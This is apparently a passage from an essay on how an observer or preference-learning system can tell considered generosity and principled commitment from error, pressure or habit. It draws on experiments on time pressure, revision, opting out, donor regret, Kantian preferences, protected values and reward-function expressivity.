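Carl passes every check for confusion, but he may still wish that he gave less. To find out, an observer can look at how long he took to decide on his gifts, whether he changes them when he gets the chance, whether he would have avoided being asked, and what he says about the gifts years later. Each of these helps only if the observer assumes something about which behaviour best reflects Carl's values.

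### Does hurry make people generous?

One such assumption is that second thoughts are better than first ones. If people give on impulse but would keep their money after thinking, an observer who trusts second thoughts should treat quick gifts as errors. The best-known evidence for intuitive giving comes from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012), by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak. They argued that people get into the habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them in daily life, where people meet again and remember how others treated them. In their view, people carry the habit into one-off anonymous games, where it loses them money, and drop it if they have time to think. In one of their experiments, students with less than 10 seconds to decide gave more to a common pot than students who had to wait at least 10 seconds.

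In *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017), 21 laboratories repeated that experiment with 3,596 people. Participants who had to hurry gave 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait, with a 95% interval from 2.6 points less to 1.9 points more. In the original experiment, the hurried participants gave 8.6 points more. More than a third of the participants in the replication failed the comprehension questions, but excluding those people made little difference.

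The original analysis had found a larger gap of 15 points because it dropped everyone who broke the time rule. When Bouwmeester and colleagues did the same, they found a 10-point gap. But 66% of the hurried participants had missed the deadline, so this analysis compares the quickest third of one group with nearly all of the other. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 70% of their money, while the other half decide slowly and give 50%, whatever their instructions. The hurried group and the other group would then both give 60% on average. If the researchers drop the slow people from the hurried group, its average rises to 70%, and a 10-point gap appears even though hurrying didn't change what anyone gave.

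Keeping everyone in the analysis has the opposite weakness, because people who ignore a deadline make its effect look smaller. But the instruction did speed people up. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the hurried group averaged between 11 and 16 seconds and the other group between 22 and 34.

Rand's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) pooled 67 studies and found that intuition favours cooperation. *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found an effect of 2.2 percentage points. The effect depended on six experiments that told people to rely on emotion instead of reason, which participants may have taken as a request to be nice. Without those six, the effect was 1 point and not statistically significant. A single experiment would need about 50,000 people to detect an effect that small reliably.

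The results of individual experiments still conflict. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, designed their experiment to avoid missed deadlines and found more cooperation under time pressure. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016) showed the instructions and the time limit on the same screen, so that people could not think before the clock started, and found less cooperation under time pressure. Capraro's newer meta-analysis, *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (2024), concludes that intuition mainly favours self-protection: people avoid being harmed, avoid harming others, and dislike ending up with less than others.

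An average near zero could also hide opposite effects in different people. In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, Chen and Krajbich (2018) had 102 people make 200 choices each, such as whether to take 95 points and leave a partner 18, or take 85 and leave the partner 21. When people had only two seconds to choose, those who were generous at their own pace became more generous, and those who were selfish became more selfish. In *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, Andrighetto, Capraro and colleagues report a similar pattern across studies: prosocial people are quick to cooperate and individualists are quick to defect.

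Chen and Krajbich explain this with a drift-diffusion model in which people start out closer to the choice they usually make. Suppose a woman's evidence slightly favours keeping her money, with a drift of 0.2 and a noise variance of 1 per unit of time, but she starts half a unit from the midpoint towards giving. If time pressure sets the thresholds 2 units apart, she gives 67% of the time, compared with 40% if she had started at the midpoint. With more time and thresholds 4 units apart, she gives 43% of the time, compared with 31%. Her habit of giving therefore adds 27 percentage points under time pressure, but only 12 when she has more time.

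Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used mouse movements in *Intrachoice Dynamics Shape Social Decisions* to trace the difference mainly to the order in which people consider the payoffs. Selfish participants considered their own payoff first, while generous ones started with the other person's.

A habit of giving may be something the woman picked up without thinking, or it may come from years of deciding that she ought to give. When the psychiatrists Carl Fellner and John Marshall interviewed kidney donors for *Kidney Donors: The Myth of Informed Consent* (1970), most said they had decided as soon as they heard of the need, before any doctor explained the risks. They had many weeks to back out. But Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund found that hurried people also make more of the contributions that leave everyone poorer. Speed is therefore a reason to check for a slip or a misunderstanding, but it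 doesn't show that there was one.

### What a minute of thought changes

We learn little about how one person's choice develops by comparing people who decide quickly with people who decide slowly. In *Please Take a Minute*, Kessler, Kivimaki and colleagues (2023) tracked each participant's choice for 60 seconds. Participants decided whether to give up $1 so that somebody else would get an amount between $0 and $10. They could change their answer at any time during the minute, and the computer then picked a second at random and carried out the answer recorded at that second. Participants therefore had an incentive to enter a first answer quickly and to update it as soon as they changed their minds.

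With more thought, people gave less when giving was wasteful and more when it did a lot of good. In the simplest version, where the other person had no decision to make, the share who gave fell by about 3 percentage points between the first and last answer when the gift was worth nothing to the recipient, and rose by 8 points when it was worth $10. According to the fitted lines, more thought made no difference when the gift was worth about $2.50 to the recipient. In the prisoner's dilemma version, where both people could give, that value was about $5. Earlier researchers had often used a prisoner's dilemma in which $1 became $2, which helps explain why some concluded that thinking makes people selfish.

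A drop in noise alone would produce a similar pattern, because careful choosers turn down more bad bargains and accept more good ones. If we treat the participants in the simple version as one logit chooser, the fitted lines imply that the altruism weight rose from 0.21 for first answers to 0.24 for last answers, while the noise scale fell from $1.33 to $1.14. On this rough calculation, people became a little more altruistic and a little less erratic.

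Kessler and colleagues argue that the preferences themselves changed. They had another group make the same choices between two accounts of their own, where taking $1 from one put up to $10 in the other. Participants who changed their answer took 13 seconds on average to settle on a final one, compared with 21 seconds when the money would go to someone else. When a transfer at least doubled the money, thinking it over made people 5 percentage points more likely to give to another person but had no systematic effect on transfers between their own accounts.

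This is good evidence against trouble with the arithmetic. It doesn't rule out the possibility that some people's values stay the same but they need longer to work out how much they care about a stranger than to see that $5 is more than $1. The size of the change is also uncertain. The increase at $10 was 7 points over both games, but it shrank to between 1 and 5 in six stricter checks, which replaced hasty first answers or left out participants whose first answers didn't follow the exchange rate.

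Kessler and colleagues leave open whether a system should honour a person's first answer or their last. The last answer fits the standard of considered judgement better, since it takes more account of what the gift achieves. But people can also use a minute to find an excuse. *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (Christine Exley, 2016) shows that people treat a small risk of a donation failing as a reason to keep their money, although they tolerate similar risks when the money is for themselves. If someone talks themselves out of a gift this way, the extra thought has not improved their judgement.

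For most choices the two answers agree, because in any one game about four people in five never changed their answer. The difference matters most in deciding where a system should get its data. People who chose at their own pace, without having to spend a full minute, took roughly five seconds, about as long as the others took to give their first answers. Records of ordinary choices may therefore consist largely of first answers. A system that learned from donations at supermarket checkouts could overestimate how much people want to give to wasteful charities and underestimate how much they want to give to effective ones.

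### When response times reveal a preference

Response times have another use, which doesn't depend on whether quick or slow choices are better. Logit choice models assume that the option a person chooses less often is worth less to them, which can be wrong if the noise has a different shape from the one the model assumes. Suppose a stranger looks hungry on one occasion in five. On that occasion, giving the stranger $10 is worth $20 more to a person than keeping it, and on the other four it is worth $2 less. The person gives only 20% of the time, yet giving is worth $2.40 more on average.

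In *Time will tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show that response times can reveal which option is better on average without any assumption about the shape of the noise. The method assumes that the noise averages out to zero and that people decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. The observer counts how often the person has picked each option by one second, by two seconds, and so on. If one option is ahead at every cut-off, the person prefers it.

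This works because a quick choice indicates a large difference in value at that moment. If refusals are ahead at every cut-off, large advantages for keeping the money were at least as common as equally large advantages for giving it, and the same holds for medium and small ones. The average difference in value must therefore favour keeping.

Suppose the person above has 100 chances to give. They give 20 times, quickly, because a hungry face makes the decision easy, and refuse 80 times, slowly. After one second the count may be 20 gifts to no refusals, and at the end it is 20 to 80. Neither option is ahead throughout, so these data don't reveal a preference, and the system should not report one. The data are also evidence against plain logit choice, since Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the standard models from economics and psychology always produce data in which one option stays ahead.

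A habit can mislead this method. Under time pressure, the woman with a head start towards giving would have more gifts than refusals at every cut-off, even though her evidence favours keeping the money. Her gifts are quick because of where she starts, but the method takes their speed as a sign of a strong preference. Outside the laboratory, response times also depend on slow websites and ringing phones.

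Even with perfect timing, the method only separates values from noise, so it can't tell Ruth from Carl.

### Letting people change their answer

Showing people a choice again is a more direct way to find out whether they consider it a mistake. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They first asked people, with money at stake, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was that somebody who picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C. People then chose between lotteries, and some choices broke rules they had just adopted. The experimenters pointed out each conflict and let them change the choices, give up the rule, or keep both. Many people changed their choices to fit the rule, so by their own standard the earlier choices had been mistakes.

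The same procedure would also work for gifts, and could show which of two contradictory gifts was the mistake. Suppose the student who gave $2 at one exchange rate and $5 at another sees both choices side by side. If she raises the first gift, her mistake was giving too little, and if she lowers the second, it was giving too much. She may also leave both unchanged. Students who always split the money equally would probably see nothing to correct.

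People don't always change their choices when given an argument for consistency. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people written arguments for and against Savage's axiom, a rule for choosing between gambles. Most of those who had broken the rule continued to break it.

An experimenter who points out a conflict implies that something needs fixing. To guard against people who would approve any rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered opposite rules, which far fewer people adopted. A designer can similarly ask people to review some gifts that involve no conflict. If people change 30% of the conflicting gifts and 12% of the others, the conflict accounts for only 18 percentage points, and the other 12 may come from restlessness or a wish to please. The designer should also ask people to review their refusals, since otherwise they can only correct their generous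 choices.

When someone changes their mind about a sacrifice, the change is better evidence of an error if it returns to what they had planned beforehand than if it departs from everything they had said. The man who pledges too much at a dinner and wants to cancel the next morning may have recovered his judgement, or he may simply have stopped thinking about the people the money was for. His January budget helps us tell which, because he wrote it before he drank the wine and before he had anything to regret.

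Revision works best for slips and for choices that break the person's own rules. It does little to correct false beliefs unless the second screen contains new information, since a donor who still trusts a dishonest charity will confirm her gift. It may not help with Carl either, because if the stranger's gain is on the screen when he reviews his choice, his planner adds the same weight as before and he gives again.

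### Letting people leave

If Carl gives because he can't bear a disappointed face, he has a reason to avoid the situation. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes tested how many people would do so in *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me* (2006). Participants had $10 to divide with somebody who didn't yet know about the game. They could instead leave with $9, and the other person would get nothing and never learn about the game.

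About a third of participants paid $1 to leave rather than decide how much of $10 to give another person. Selfishness doesn't explain this, because they could have stayed and kept all $10, and neither does concern for the other person, because they could have kept $9 and given away $1. They seem to have paid to avoid choosing between giving money and looking mean. In another version, where the recipient would never learn where any money came from, only one of 24 participants paid to leave.

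DellaVigna, List and Malmendier found the same kind of avoidance in their door-to-door fund-raiser. When a flyer announced the time of the visit, 9% to 25% fewer households opened the door. When the flyer also had a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28% to 42%. The fall was concentrated in donations under $10.

That is what we would expect from their estimate of the pressure. If refusing feels as bad as losing $3.80, somebody who gets nothing out of a donation will give $3 to avoid refusing, but not $20. Pressure on the doorstep can therefore explain small gifts much better than large ones. Well over half of the giving remained even when people could prevent the visit by ticking a box, so pressure is far from the whole explanation.

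If people stop giving when they can easily leave, their giving is weak evidence that they wanted to help, but it isn't evidence of an error. The system should correct its estimate of the altruism weight, most simply by estimating it from choices that the person could have avoided without losing anything and without anyone knowing.

Leaving can have other explanations. In *Avoiding the Ask* (2017), Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hannah Trachtman placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main entrances of a supermarket. When the bell ringers said "Please give today" instead of standing silent, giving rose sharply, but many more shoppers went out of their way to use another door. The researchers suggest that a direct request stirs empathy, and that people who know this about themselves avoid being asked. A shopper who avoids the bell ringer may be escaping pressure she resents, or a concern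 for others that she would act on if she let herself feel it. Her detour alone doesn't show whether she stands by giving or by avoiding the request.

Offering people a way out can also fail to reveal pressure if others will know they took it. A man whose brother needs a kidney cannot freely refuse by ticking a box, because his family will find out. Transplant centres therefore let reluctant donors withdraw in private, and tell the family only that the donor is not suitable. If he had this offer, believed the centre would keep his secret, and still donated, that is much better evidence of what he wants than a consent form signed with his mother in the waiting room.

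Offering the chance to pay $1 to avoid being asked could distinguish Ruth from one version of Carl. Ruth never pays, because she can keep the money or give it without regret. Carl will pay if he foresees that he would give more than $1 against his own values. But this works only if the added weight doesn't affect his decision whether to stay. If his planner also includes what the stranger would lose by his leaving, he will stay and give, and his choices won't distinguish him from Ruth.

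### Asking afterwards

Some sacrifices are too large to repeat or take back, so the observer has to ask the person how they see it now. For *Long-Term Follow-Up of Living Kidney Donors* (1999), Johnson, Anderson and colleagues sent questionnaires to 979 people who had donated a kidney at the University of Minnesota between 1984 and 1996. Of the 60% who replied, 4% were dissatisfied and regretted donating.

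The low figure is strong evidence against treating kidney donation as a typical mistake, but it is probably too low. Donors who felt bitter may have been less willing to fill in a form from the hospital. If non-responders regretted donating three times as often as responders, the overall rate of regret would be about 7%. The few donors who die from the operation can't reply. Hospitals also screen out candidates who seem unsure or under pressure, so the result is weak evidence of how those people would have felt.

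Donors who do reply have reasons to say they are content. They can't get the kidney back, and the loss is easier to live with if they decide it was worthwhile. Admitting regret may also hurt the recipient, often a brother, daughter or husband. Suppose only three in ten regretful donors admit it, and no contented donor claims regret. The true rate of regret would then be about 13%, and among donors who say they have no regrets it would still be about 10%, so their answer is only weak evidence that they are content. Under the same assumptions, every donor who admits regret does feel it.

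Private surveys by somebody other than the hospital would reduce this problem. Response times might also help. *Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) proposes using them to measure and correct for distortions in survey answers. A long hesitation before "I would do it again" could mean that the donor almost said no, or that the donor was remembering a hard year.

Rationalisation can't fully explain the low rate, because donors' answers depended on what happened to the recipient. Donors whose recipient died within a year had 3.3 times the odds of saying that they would not donate again. If the ordinary rate is 4%, theirs would be about 12%, so the great majority would still donate again. But this result also means that regret partly reflects bad luck, and bad luck doesn't make a decision an error. A useful questionnaire would therefore ask donors whether the decision was right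 given what they knew at the time, and separately whether anything about life after the operation surprised them. A bad surprise may point to a false belief, like the undercover agent's.

Regret after giving also means little unless it is compared with regret after refusing, which a survey of donors alone can't measure. If 4% of donors regret donating and 15% of people who refused to donate to a relative regret refusing, the refusals are the better place to look for mistakes.

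For *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought* (2014), David Rand and Ziv Epstein collected published interviews with 51 people who had received the Carnegie Hero Medal for risking their lives to save others. They asked 312 participants to rate how the rescuers seemed to have decided. The raters judged that most had acted on intuition, even when there had been time to think.

These interviews are better evidence of how rescuers remember deciding than of whether they approve of what they did. Rescuers also answer modestly, since people expect a hero to say "I just did what anyone would do." About a fifth of the medals go to people who died and so can't be asked whether it was worth it.

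The sample also leaves out everyone who didn't attempt a rescue. Suppose 1,000 people see somebody drowning. Half act at once, and of these 50 jump in and 450 back away. The other half stop to think, and five of them jump in. Then 91% of the rescuers acted on intuition, although 90% of the people who acted on intuition backed away. The interviews are therefore compatible both with the view that intuition makes people heroic and with the view that it usually makes them back away.

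Later endorsement fits the standard of considered judgement best, but it shares a weakness of that standard, because Hill's deferential wife would sincerely endorse her sacrifices.

Where people can repeat a sacrifice, what they do next is often better evidence than an interview. A lifeboat volunteer who nearly drowned in one storm, and knows that nobody would blame her for resigning, can tell an interviewer she has no regrets without risking anything. If she goes out in the next storm, that is stronger evidence that she stands by her choice, because she is risking her life again.

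## Recognising principled acts that do not respond to cost

A lifeboat volunteer who answers every call, in a light swell or a gale, may have decided long ago that she will not leave people in the water, or she may have stopped noticing the weather. Her record looks the same in both cases because the danger does not affect what she does.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this kind of indifference. When Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund changed which contribution earned players the most, people who chose quickly gave about the same as before, which suggested that they had not worked out the payoffs. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) treat indifference to cost as a possible sign of a moral motive. They describe somebody who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. If the volunteer stops coming after the charity sends the date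 to work elsewhere, the date was probably the reason. A volunteer who keeps coming, even when the shifts get longer, seems to care about the work.

Mao and colleagues saw that this reasoning can go wrong because some people respond little to any cost. They therefore proposed two conditions for saying that one agent acts more morally than another: the first agent should respond less to cost than the second when the act matters morally, and it should still respond to cost when the act has no moral importance.

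The researchers tested the idea on artificial agents in a simulated orchard. A tall agent could reach and eat any fruit, while a short agent could eat only yellow fruit and often failed to get it. The tall agent helped by picking a yellow fruit that the short one had tried for and dropping it within reach. The researchers then widened a strip of desert between the yellow and red fruit, so that helping meant walking longer without eating. They trained three tall agents, each penalised for getting ahead of its partner, with penalty strengths of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. As the desert widened, the agent with the strongest penalty kept helping the most, and the one with the weakest stopped.

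The researchers did not run the comparison with a morally neutral task, and they wrote that they "cannot conclude anything yet" about the agents' moral cognition. All three agents also traded their own fruit against inequality at a fixed rate, so none of them had a principle to detect. The experiment shows that agents with a stronger concern about inequality keep acting on it when they must give up more fruit, but this is also true of agents with a large altruism weight. Melting Pot 2.0, a public collection of test games for groups of artificial agents, includes a version of the orchard, but nobody seems to have published the missing comparison.

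### What an altruism weight does with a promise

Suppose Nadia promises on three occasions to drive her neighbour to the airport, which saves him a $20 bus fare each time. Keeping the promise means turning down work that would pay $10 on one occasion, $100 on another and $500 on the third. She drives him every time.

In a model with only an altruism weight a and a noise scale μ, the last drive is worth 20a − 500 dollars to her. If it was not a mistake, a must be above 25. A system that used this weight would predict that she would give up $1,000 of her savings so that a stranger could have $50, which she would not do.

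Now suppose the system also watches her when neighbours ask for the same lift and she has promised nothing. She says no at all three prices. If these requests are as common as the promised ones at each price, she drives half the time at $10, $100 and $500. To match this, the log odds of driving, (20a − c)/μ, would have to be zero at every cost c, which no finite μ allows. The best-fitting model therefore treats her choices as random, although anyone who knew about the promises could predict every choice.

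Using parameter values from her other choices doesn't help either. Suppose the system estimates a = 0.2 and μ = $5 from her gifts to charity. It would then give the $100 drive a probability of about one in 200 million. Adding a lapse rate of 2% raises the probability to 1%, but almost all of that comes from lapses, so the system would classify her drive to the airport as an accident.

### Rules as limits on what a person will do

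One alternative is to treat the promise as a limit on her options. She chooses by the logit rule among the acts she regards as permitted, and never picks the others:

P(x) = exp(U(x)/μ) / Σ exp(U(y)/μ) if x is permitted, and 0 if it is not,

where the sum runs only over permitted options. For sequences of acts, the person maximises total reward subject to the condition that the expected number of violations stays below some small limit. Inferring the limits from behaviour is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry start from a known reward function and repeatedly add whichever prohibition does most to raise the probability of the observed behaviour.

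This method gets the most information from cases where a person is tempted to break a promise. With a = 0.2, μ = $5 and a 2% lapse rate, Nadia would drive her neighbour about 24% of the time at a cost of $10 even if promises meant nothing to her. Someone with the same lapse rate who treats promises as binding would do so 99% of the time. Keeping one promise at $10 multiplies the odds that Nadia treats promises as binding by about four. Keeping one at $100 multiplies them by 99, and, as with large gifts, a higher cost adds almost nothing. If one person in 100 treats promises this way, one kept promise at $100 raises the probability that Nadia does to 50%, and a second raises it to 99%.

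The method's weakness is that the designer has to know the rest of the reward function. A man who never eats pork may be following a religious rule or may dislike the taste. If the designer wrongly assumes that he likes it, the method will infer a prohibition. A single deliberate violation also rules out a strict prohibition, so a system that uses strict prohibitions needs to allow for lapses.

### Doing what would be right if everyone did it

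Another approach gives people a concern for what would happen if others acted as they do. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull write a person's utility as

U = (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x)

where π(x, y) is the person's own material payoff when they do x and the other person does y. The term π(x, x) is what they would get if both did x. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, measures what Alger and Weibull call Kantian morality, after Kant's advice to act only on principles that one could want everybody to follow. They also offer a reason to expect it. As *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) reports, they proved that evolution leads to a κ equal to the degree to which people tend to meet others like themselves, and so to zero if people meet at random.

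Many experiments that economists use to measure altruism cannot distinguish it from κ. In the public goods game with four players and m = 0.5, a player who puts a dollar in the pot loses 50 cents, but if all four did so, each would gain a dollar. A Kantian therefore values giving a dollar at −0.5(1 − κ) + κ, or 1.5κ − 0.5. An altruist values the same gift at 1.5a − 0.5, since the others gain $1.50 between them. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, prove a similar result for dictator games in which each player is equally likely to be the giver. If the other person receives m dollars for every dollar given, altruists give everything when a exceeds 1/m, and Kantians do so when κ exceeds 1/m.

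Games in which one player moves first can separate the two. In one such trust game, the first player can either leave both players with 30 points or invest. If the first player invests, the second can share, so that both get R points, or keep most of the points, so that the first gets 10 and the second 90. Suppose a woman would share if she moved second, but expects her partner not to. When she moves first, raising R from 50 to 70 doesn't change the outcome she expects from either choice, so it wouldn't affect her decision if she were an altruist or disliked inequality.

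If her κ is 0.25, however, her choice depends on R. Investing loses her 20 points, which count for 15 at a weight of 0.75. If both players acted as she does, each would gain R − 30 points in each role. With R = 50, that is 40 points over the two roles, which count for 10 at a weight of 0.25. This is less than 15, so she doesn't invest. With R = 70, it is 80 points, which count for 20, so she invests.

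For the 2023 version of the paper, 136 people at Tilburg University played 18 games of this general kind and said what they expected others to do. The researchers focused on 112 whose choices gave plausible estimates. The median κ was 0.10, and when the researchers sorted people into two or three types, every type had a κ between 0.09 and 0.15. These figures rose to between 0.17 and 0.24 when the researchers assumed that people value extra money less as they get more of it.

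The case for including κ is weaker for individuals. The best-fitting model included κ for only 21 of the 112 people, but included a dislike of being ahead for 77. When Van Leeuwen and Alger predicted each person's choice in one game from the other 17, adding κ to a model of attitudes to inequality raised the share of correct predictions from 55.2% to 55.5%. When the model also included reciprocity, adding κ slightly lowered that share.

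A κ of 0.1 would not stop someone from breaking a promise if keeping it meant a large enough loss. In the dictator game, someone with this weight and no other concern for the recipient gives only if the gift is worth more than ten times as much to the recipient as to the giver. Even with a κ of 1, Nadia would care about a loss she would suffer if everyone kept such promises. She would ignore only what she expects other people to do.

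### Giving the same whatever others give

That independence from other people's behaviour can be tested. In *Theories of Commitment, Altruism and Reciprocity*, Croson compares how three kinds of people would respond to what they expect others to contribute in a public goods game. Committed people give the amount they would most like everyone to give, whatever others give. Altruists give less when others give more, because the group needs their money less. People who follow a norm of reciprocity give more when others do.

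In Croson's game, each student in a group of four had 25 tokens per round. A token was worth 2 cents to a student who kept it and 1 cent to every member of the group if the student gave it. If everyone gives a token, each student gets 4 cents instead of 2, so a committed student should give all 25, whatever the others do. Before each round, the students guessed how much the rest of their group would give, and Croson paid them for accuracy. Gifts rose with these guesses for 22 of the 24 students and fell for the other two, so nobody showed a correlation of zero.

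Three further experiments compared each student's gifts with what the others actually gave. Across all four experiments, 79 of 96 students had a positive correlation and 12 had a negative one. The other five never gave anything, so their correlation was zero.

These results are strong evidence that unconditional commitment is not the usual motive, but a minority with that motive could easily go undetected. A student who meant to give about 20 tokens each time and varied a little would almost never show a correlation of exactly zero, and would be classed as reciprocal or altruistic by chance. Four such students among 24 would on average produce two of each. If the other 20 reciprocated, this would match the 22 reciprocal and two altruistic students Croson found. Even if she had found students who always gave the same amount, warm glow would have explained their giving as well as commitment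 would.

A positive correlation doesn't rule out principle either. Croson tests a reciprocity theory by the economist Robert Sugden, which describes a moral rule against taking a free ride when others are contributing. A person can follow that rule strictly, and their giving will still rise and fall with everyone else's. A confused person's giving will too, since people's gifts also respond to meaningless numbers. A designer who looks only for acts that never vary will miss most people's principles, because they have conditions.

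### Values that people refuse to trade

In *Protected Values* (1997), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca describe a stronger kind of refusal, based on values that people say they would not trade for anything else, especially money. Some people, for example, hold that nobody should destroy a natural species, whatever the benefit. They often think destroying one species is as bad as destroying a hundred. They feel obliged not to destroy one themselves, and the thought of a trade makes them angry.

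We can write this as a ranking in two steps. Let v(x) be 1 if option x violates the value and 0 if it doesn't. The person prefers x to y if v(x) is smaller than v(y), however much money is at stake, and compares U(x) with U(y) only when v is the same for both. This person responds to neither the price nor the amount of good done, so only the much greater regularity of their choices distinguishes them from the selfish and erratic person whose giving stays at 20% when the stranger's gain doubles.

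Offering people money can even make them more opposed to a deal. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals that involved giving up something they might hold sacred, such as land. Adding a payment made those who did hold it sacred more hostile to the deal. A symbolic concession from the other side, with no material benefit, made them less hostile. Neither an altruism weight nor random error would produce this pattern.

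But people give up many "absolute" values quite readily. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner asked people who had called a value absolute to think of cases where the benefits might justify violating it. Many then withdrew the claim. People were also more willing to compromise when the harm was small or unlikely. Philip Tetlock, who studies what he calls sacred values, finds that resistance weakens when someone describes the trade differently. For example, people who reject a trade between lives and money may accept the same trade if they hear that the money will save other lives.

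Real stakes have a similar effect. In *What We Say and What We Do* (2012), Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues let participants keep money if another person received electric shocks. Participants kept far more than people predicted in hypothetical versions. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people €10 to let a healthy mouse be killed, and 46% accepted. When buyers and sellers bargained over a mouse's life, 72% of sellers agreed to a price of €10 or less. If someone refuses the direct offer but would accept the same €10 from a buyer, their refusal is weak evidence that they follow a fixed rule.

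Making one exception to a principle doesn't always show that a person would abandon it for money. If Nadia breaks her promise so that she can take an injured child to hospital, she has put one moral claim above another, and she may still refuse any amount of money to break it. A system should therefore record what led a person to make an exception. It should also record the costs at which it has seen the person keep promises, up to $500 in Nadia's case, without assuming that she would keep them at any price.

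### Telling a principle from inattention

Someone who follows a principle may act the same however much they give up, but they still have to notice whether the principle applies. An observer can test this by changing the morally relevant facts while keeping the payoffs the same. The table shows how often three people would drive a neighbour to the airport, which again saves him $20.

| Person | Promised, costs $10 | Promised, costs $100 | No promise, costs $10 | No promise, costs $100 |
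|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes to nearly everything without listening | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Has an altruism weight of 4 and μ = $5 | Nearly 100% | 2% | Nearly 100% | 2% |
| Keeps promises, and otherwise has a = 0.2 and μ = $5 | 100% | 100% | 23% | Nearly 0% |

An observer who saw only the promised drives could not tell the inattentive person from the promise-keeper. The drives without a promise separate them clearly. The observer could also learn from what the driver does if the neighbour releases them from the promise. The payoffs are unchanged, but a promise-keeper is now free to take the paid work, while someone who wasn't listening will drive anyway.

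Christoph Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) describes an experiment in which pairs of players exchanged messages, and many promised to share money. Vanberg then gave some players a new partner, who had received a promise from somebody else and did not know about the switch. Players could read that earlier promise, so they knew what the new partner expected. They were still more likely to share when they had made the promise themselves. The money and the recipient's expectations were the same in both cases, so the difference came from who had made the promise.

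Another sign is whether a person avoids unnecessary costs when carrying out an act they have decided on. Nadia will keep her promise whatever it costs, but she will take a toll-free road if it gets her neighbour to the airport just as quickly. She also compares petrol prices, which meets Mao and colleagues' condition about morally neutral behaviour. A person who ignores costs will overpay in all of these situations.

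The observer can also ask the person what the act will cost, and pay a small sum for a correct answer. Nadia can say that she is giving up $500, so she has noticed the cost. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because some people think it immoral even to consider the price. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and spending the money on other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he saved the boy after long thought than if he did so at once. A mother who pays for her son's operation without looking at the bill may be careless with money, or she may feel that no amount would change her decision.

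Finally, a principle should hold in more than one setting. If Nadia keeps promises to both strangers and friends, in private and in public, and whether she is reminded by letter or by phone, her behaviour is unlikely to be a habit tied to one situation. She need not act identically everywhere, since her principle may apply differently to a casual "I'll try" and a solemn promise. She could pass all of these tests without approving of her principle.

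### Whether a reward function can represent a principle

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that reward functions have two limits besides leaving out people's reasons. A reward usually depends only on the present situation and act, whereas many preferences extend over time. Driving to the airport today counts as keeping a promise only because of what Nadia said last week. Giving each option a single number also assumes that any two options can be compared, although a person may have no common scale for loyalty to a friend and honesty to an employer.

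The objection about time has a mathematical basis. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the present situation and act. Suppose a father may give each of his two children $10 or give neither of them anything, but must not favour one. The reward function has four numbers, two for each child, one for giving and one for not giving. Both ways of treating the children equally should have the same total, and it should be the highest. But the totals for the two equal treatments together use all four numbers once, and so do the totals for the two unequal ones. Both pairs therefore have the same sum, so the unequal totals can't both be lower.

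Defenders of reward functions can reply that the difficulty arises only because the description of the situation left too much out. If it includes what the first child received, the reward for the second gift can depend on that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend reward machines, which add this sort of memory. A designer can also add a term K for keeping a promise, so that the log odds of driving are (20a + K − c)/μ. With a = 0.2 and K = $600, the model predicts that Nadia will keep all three promises and turn down most of the other requests. More generally, as Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs show, every behaviour fits some reward function.

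Inferring rules can also be similar to inferring rewards in practice. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Adriana Hugessen, Harley Wiltzer and Glen Berseth, finds that ordinary IRL methods, with small changes, learn constraints at least as well as more complicated methods designed for the purpose.

So the reply is right about what reward functions can reproduce, but less convincing about what a machine should do with the result. Nadia's choices fit a K of $600 as well as one of $600,000, but a machine acting for her with the lower figure would break a promise for $700. Her choices also fit equally well whether K is a bonus for keeping promises or a penalty for breaking them, because once she has promised, only the difference between the two options affects what she does. A machine that treats K as a bonus has a reason to get her to make as many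 promises as possible that cost little to keep.

Making K infinite also creates a problem with small risks. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), ask how an absolute prohibition should deal with them. If a broken promise is infinitely bad, Nadia should stay indoors the day before the trip, because crossing the road carries a tiny risk that she will be unable to drive. She doesn't stay indoors, because her principle forbids choosing to break a promise but doesn't require her to minimise the chance that it goes unkept. A limit on which acts are permitted therefore describes her better than a very large penalty on an outcome.

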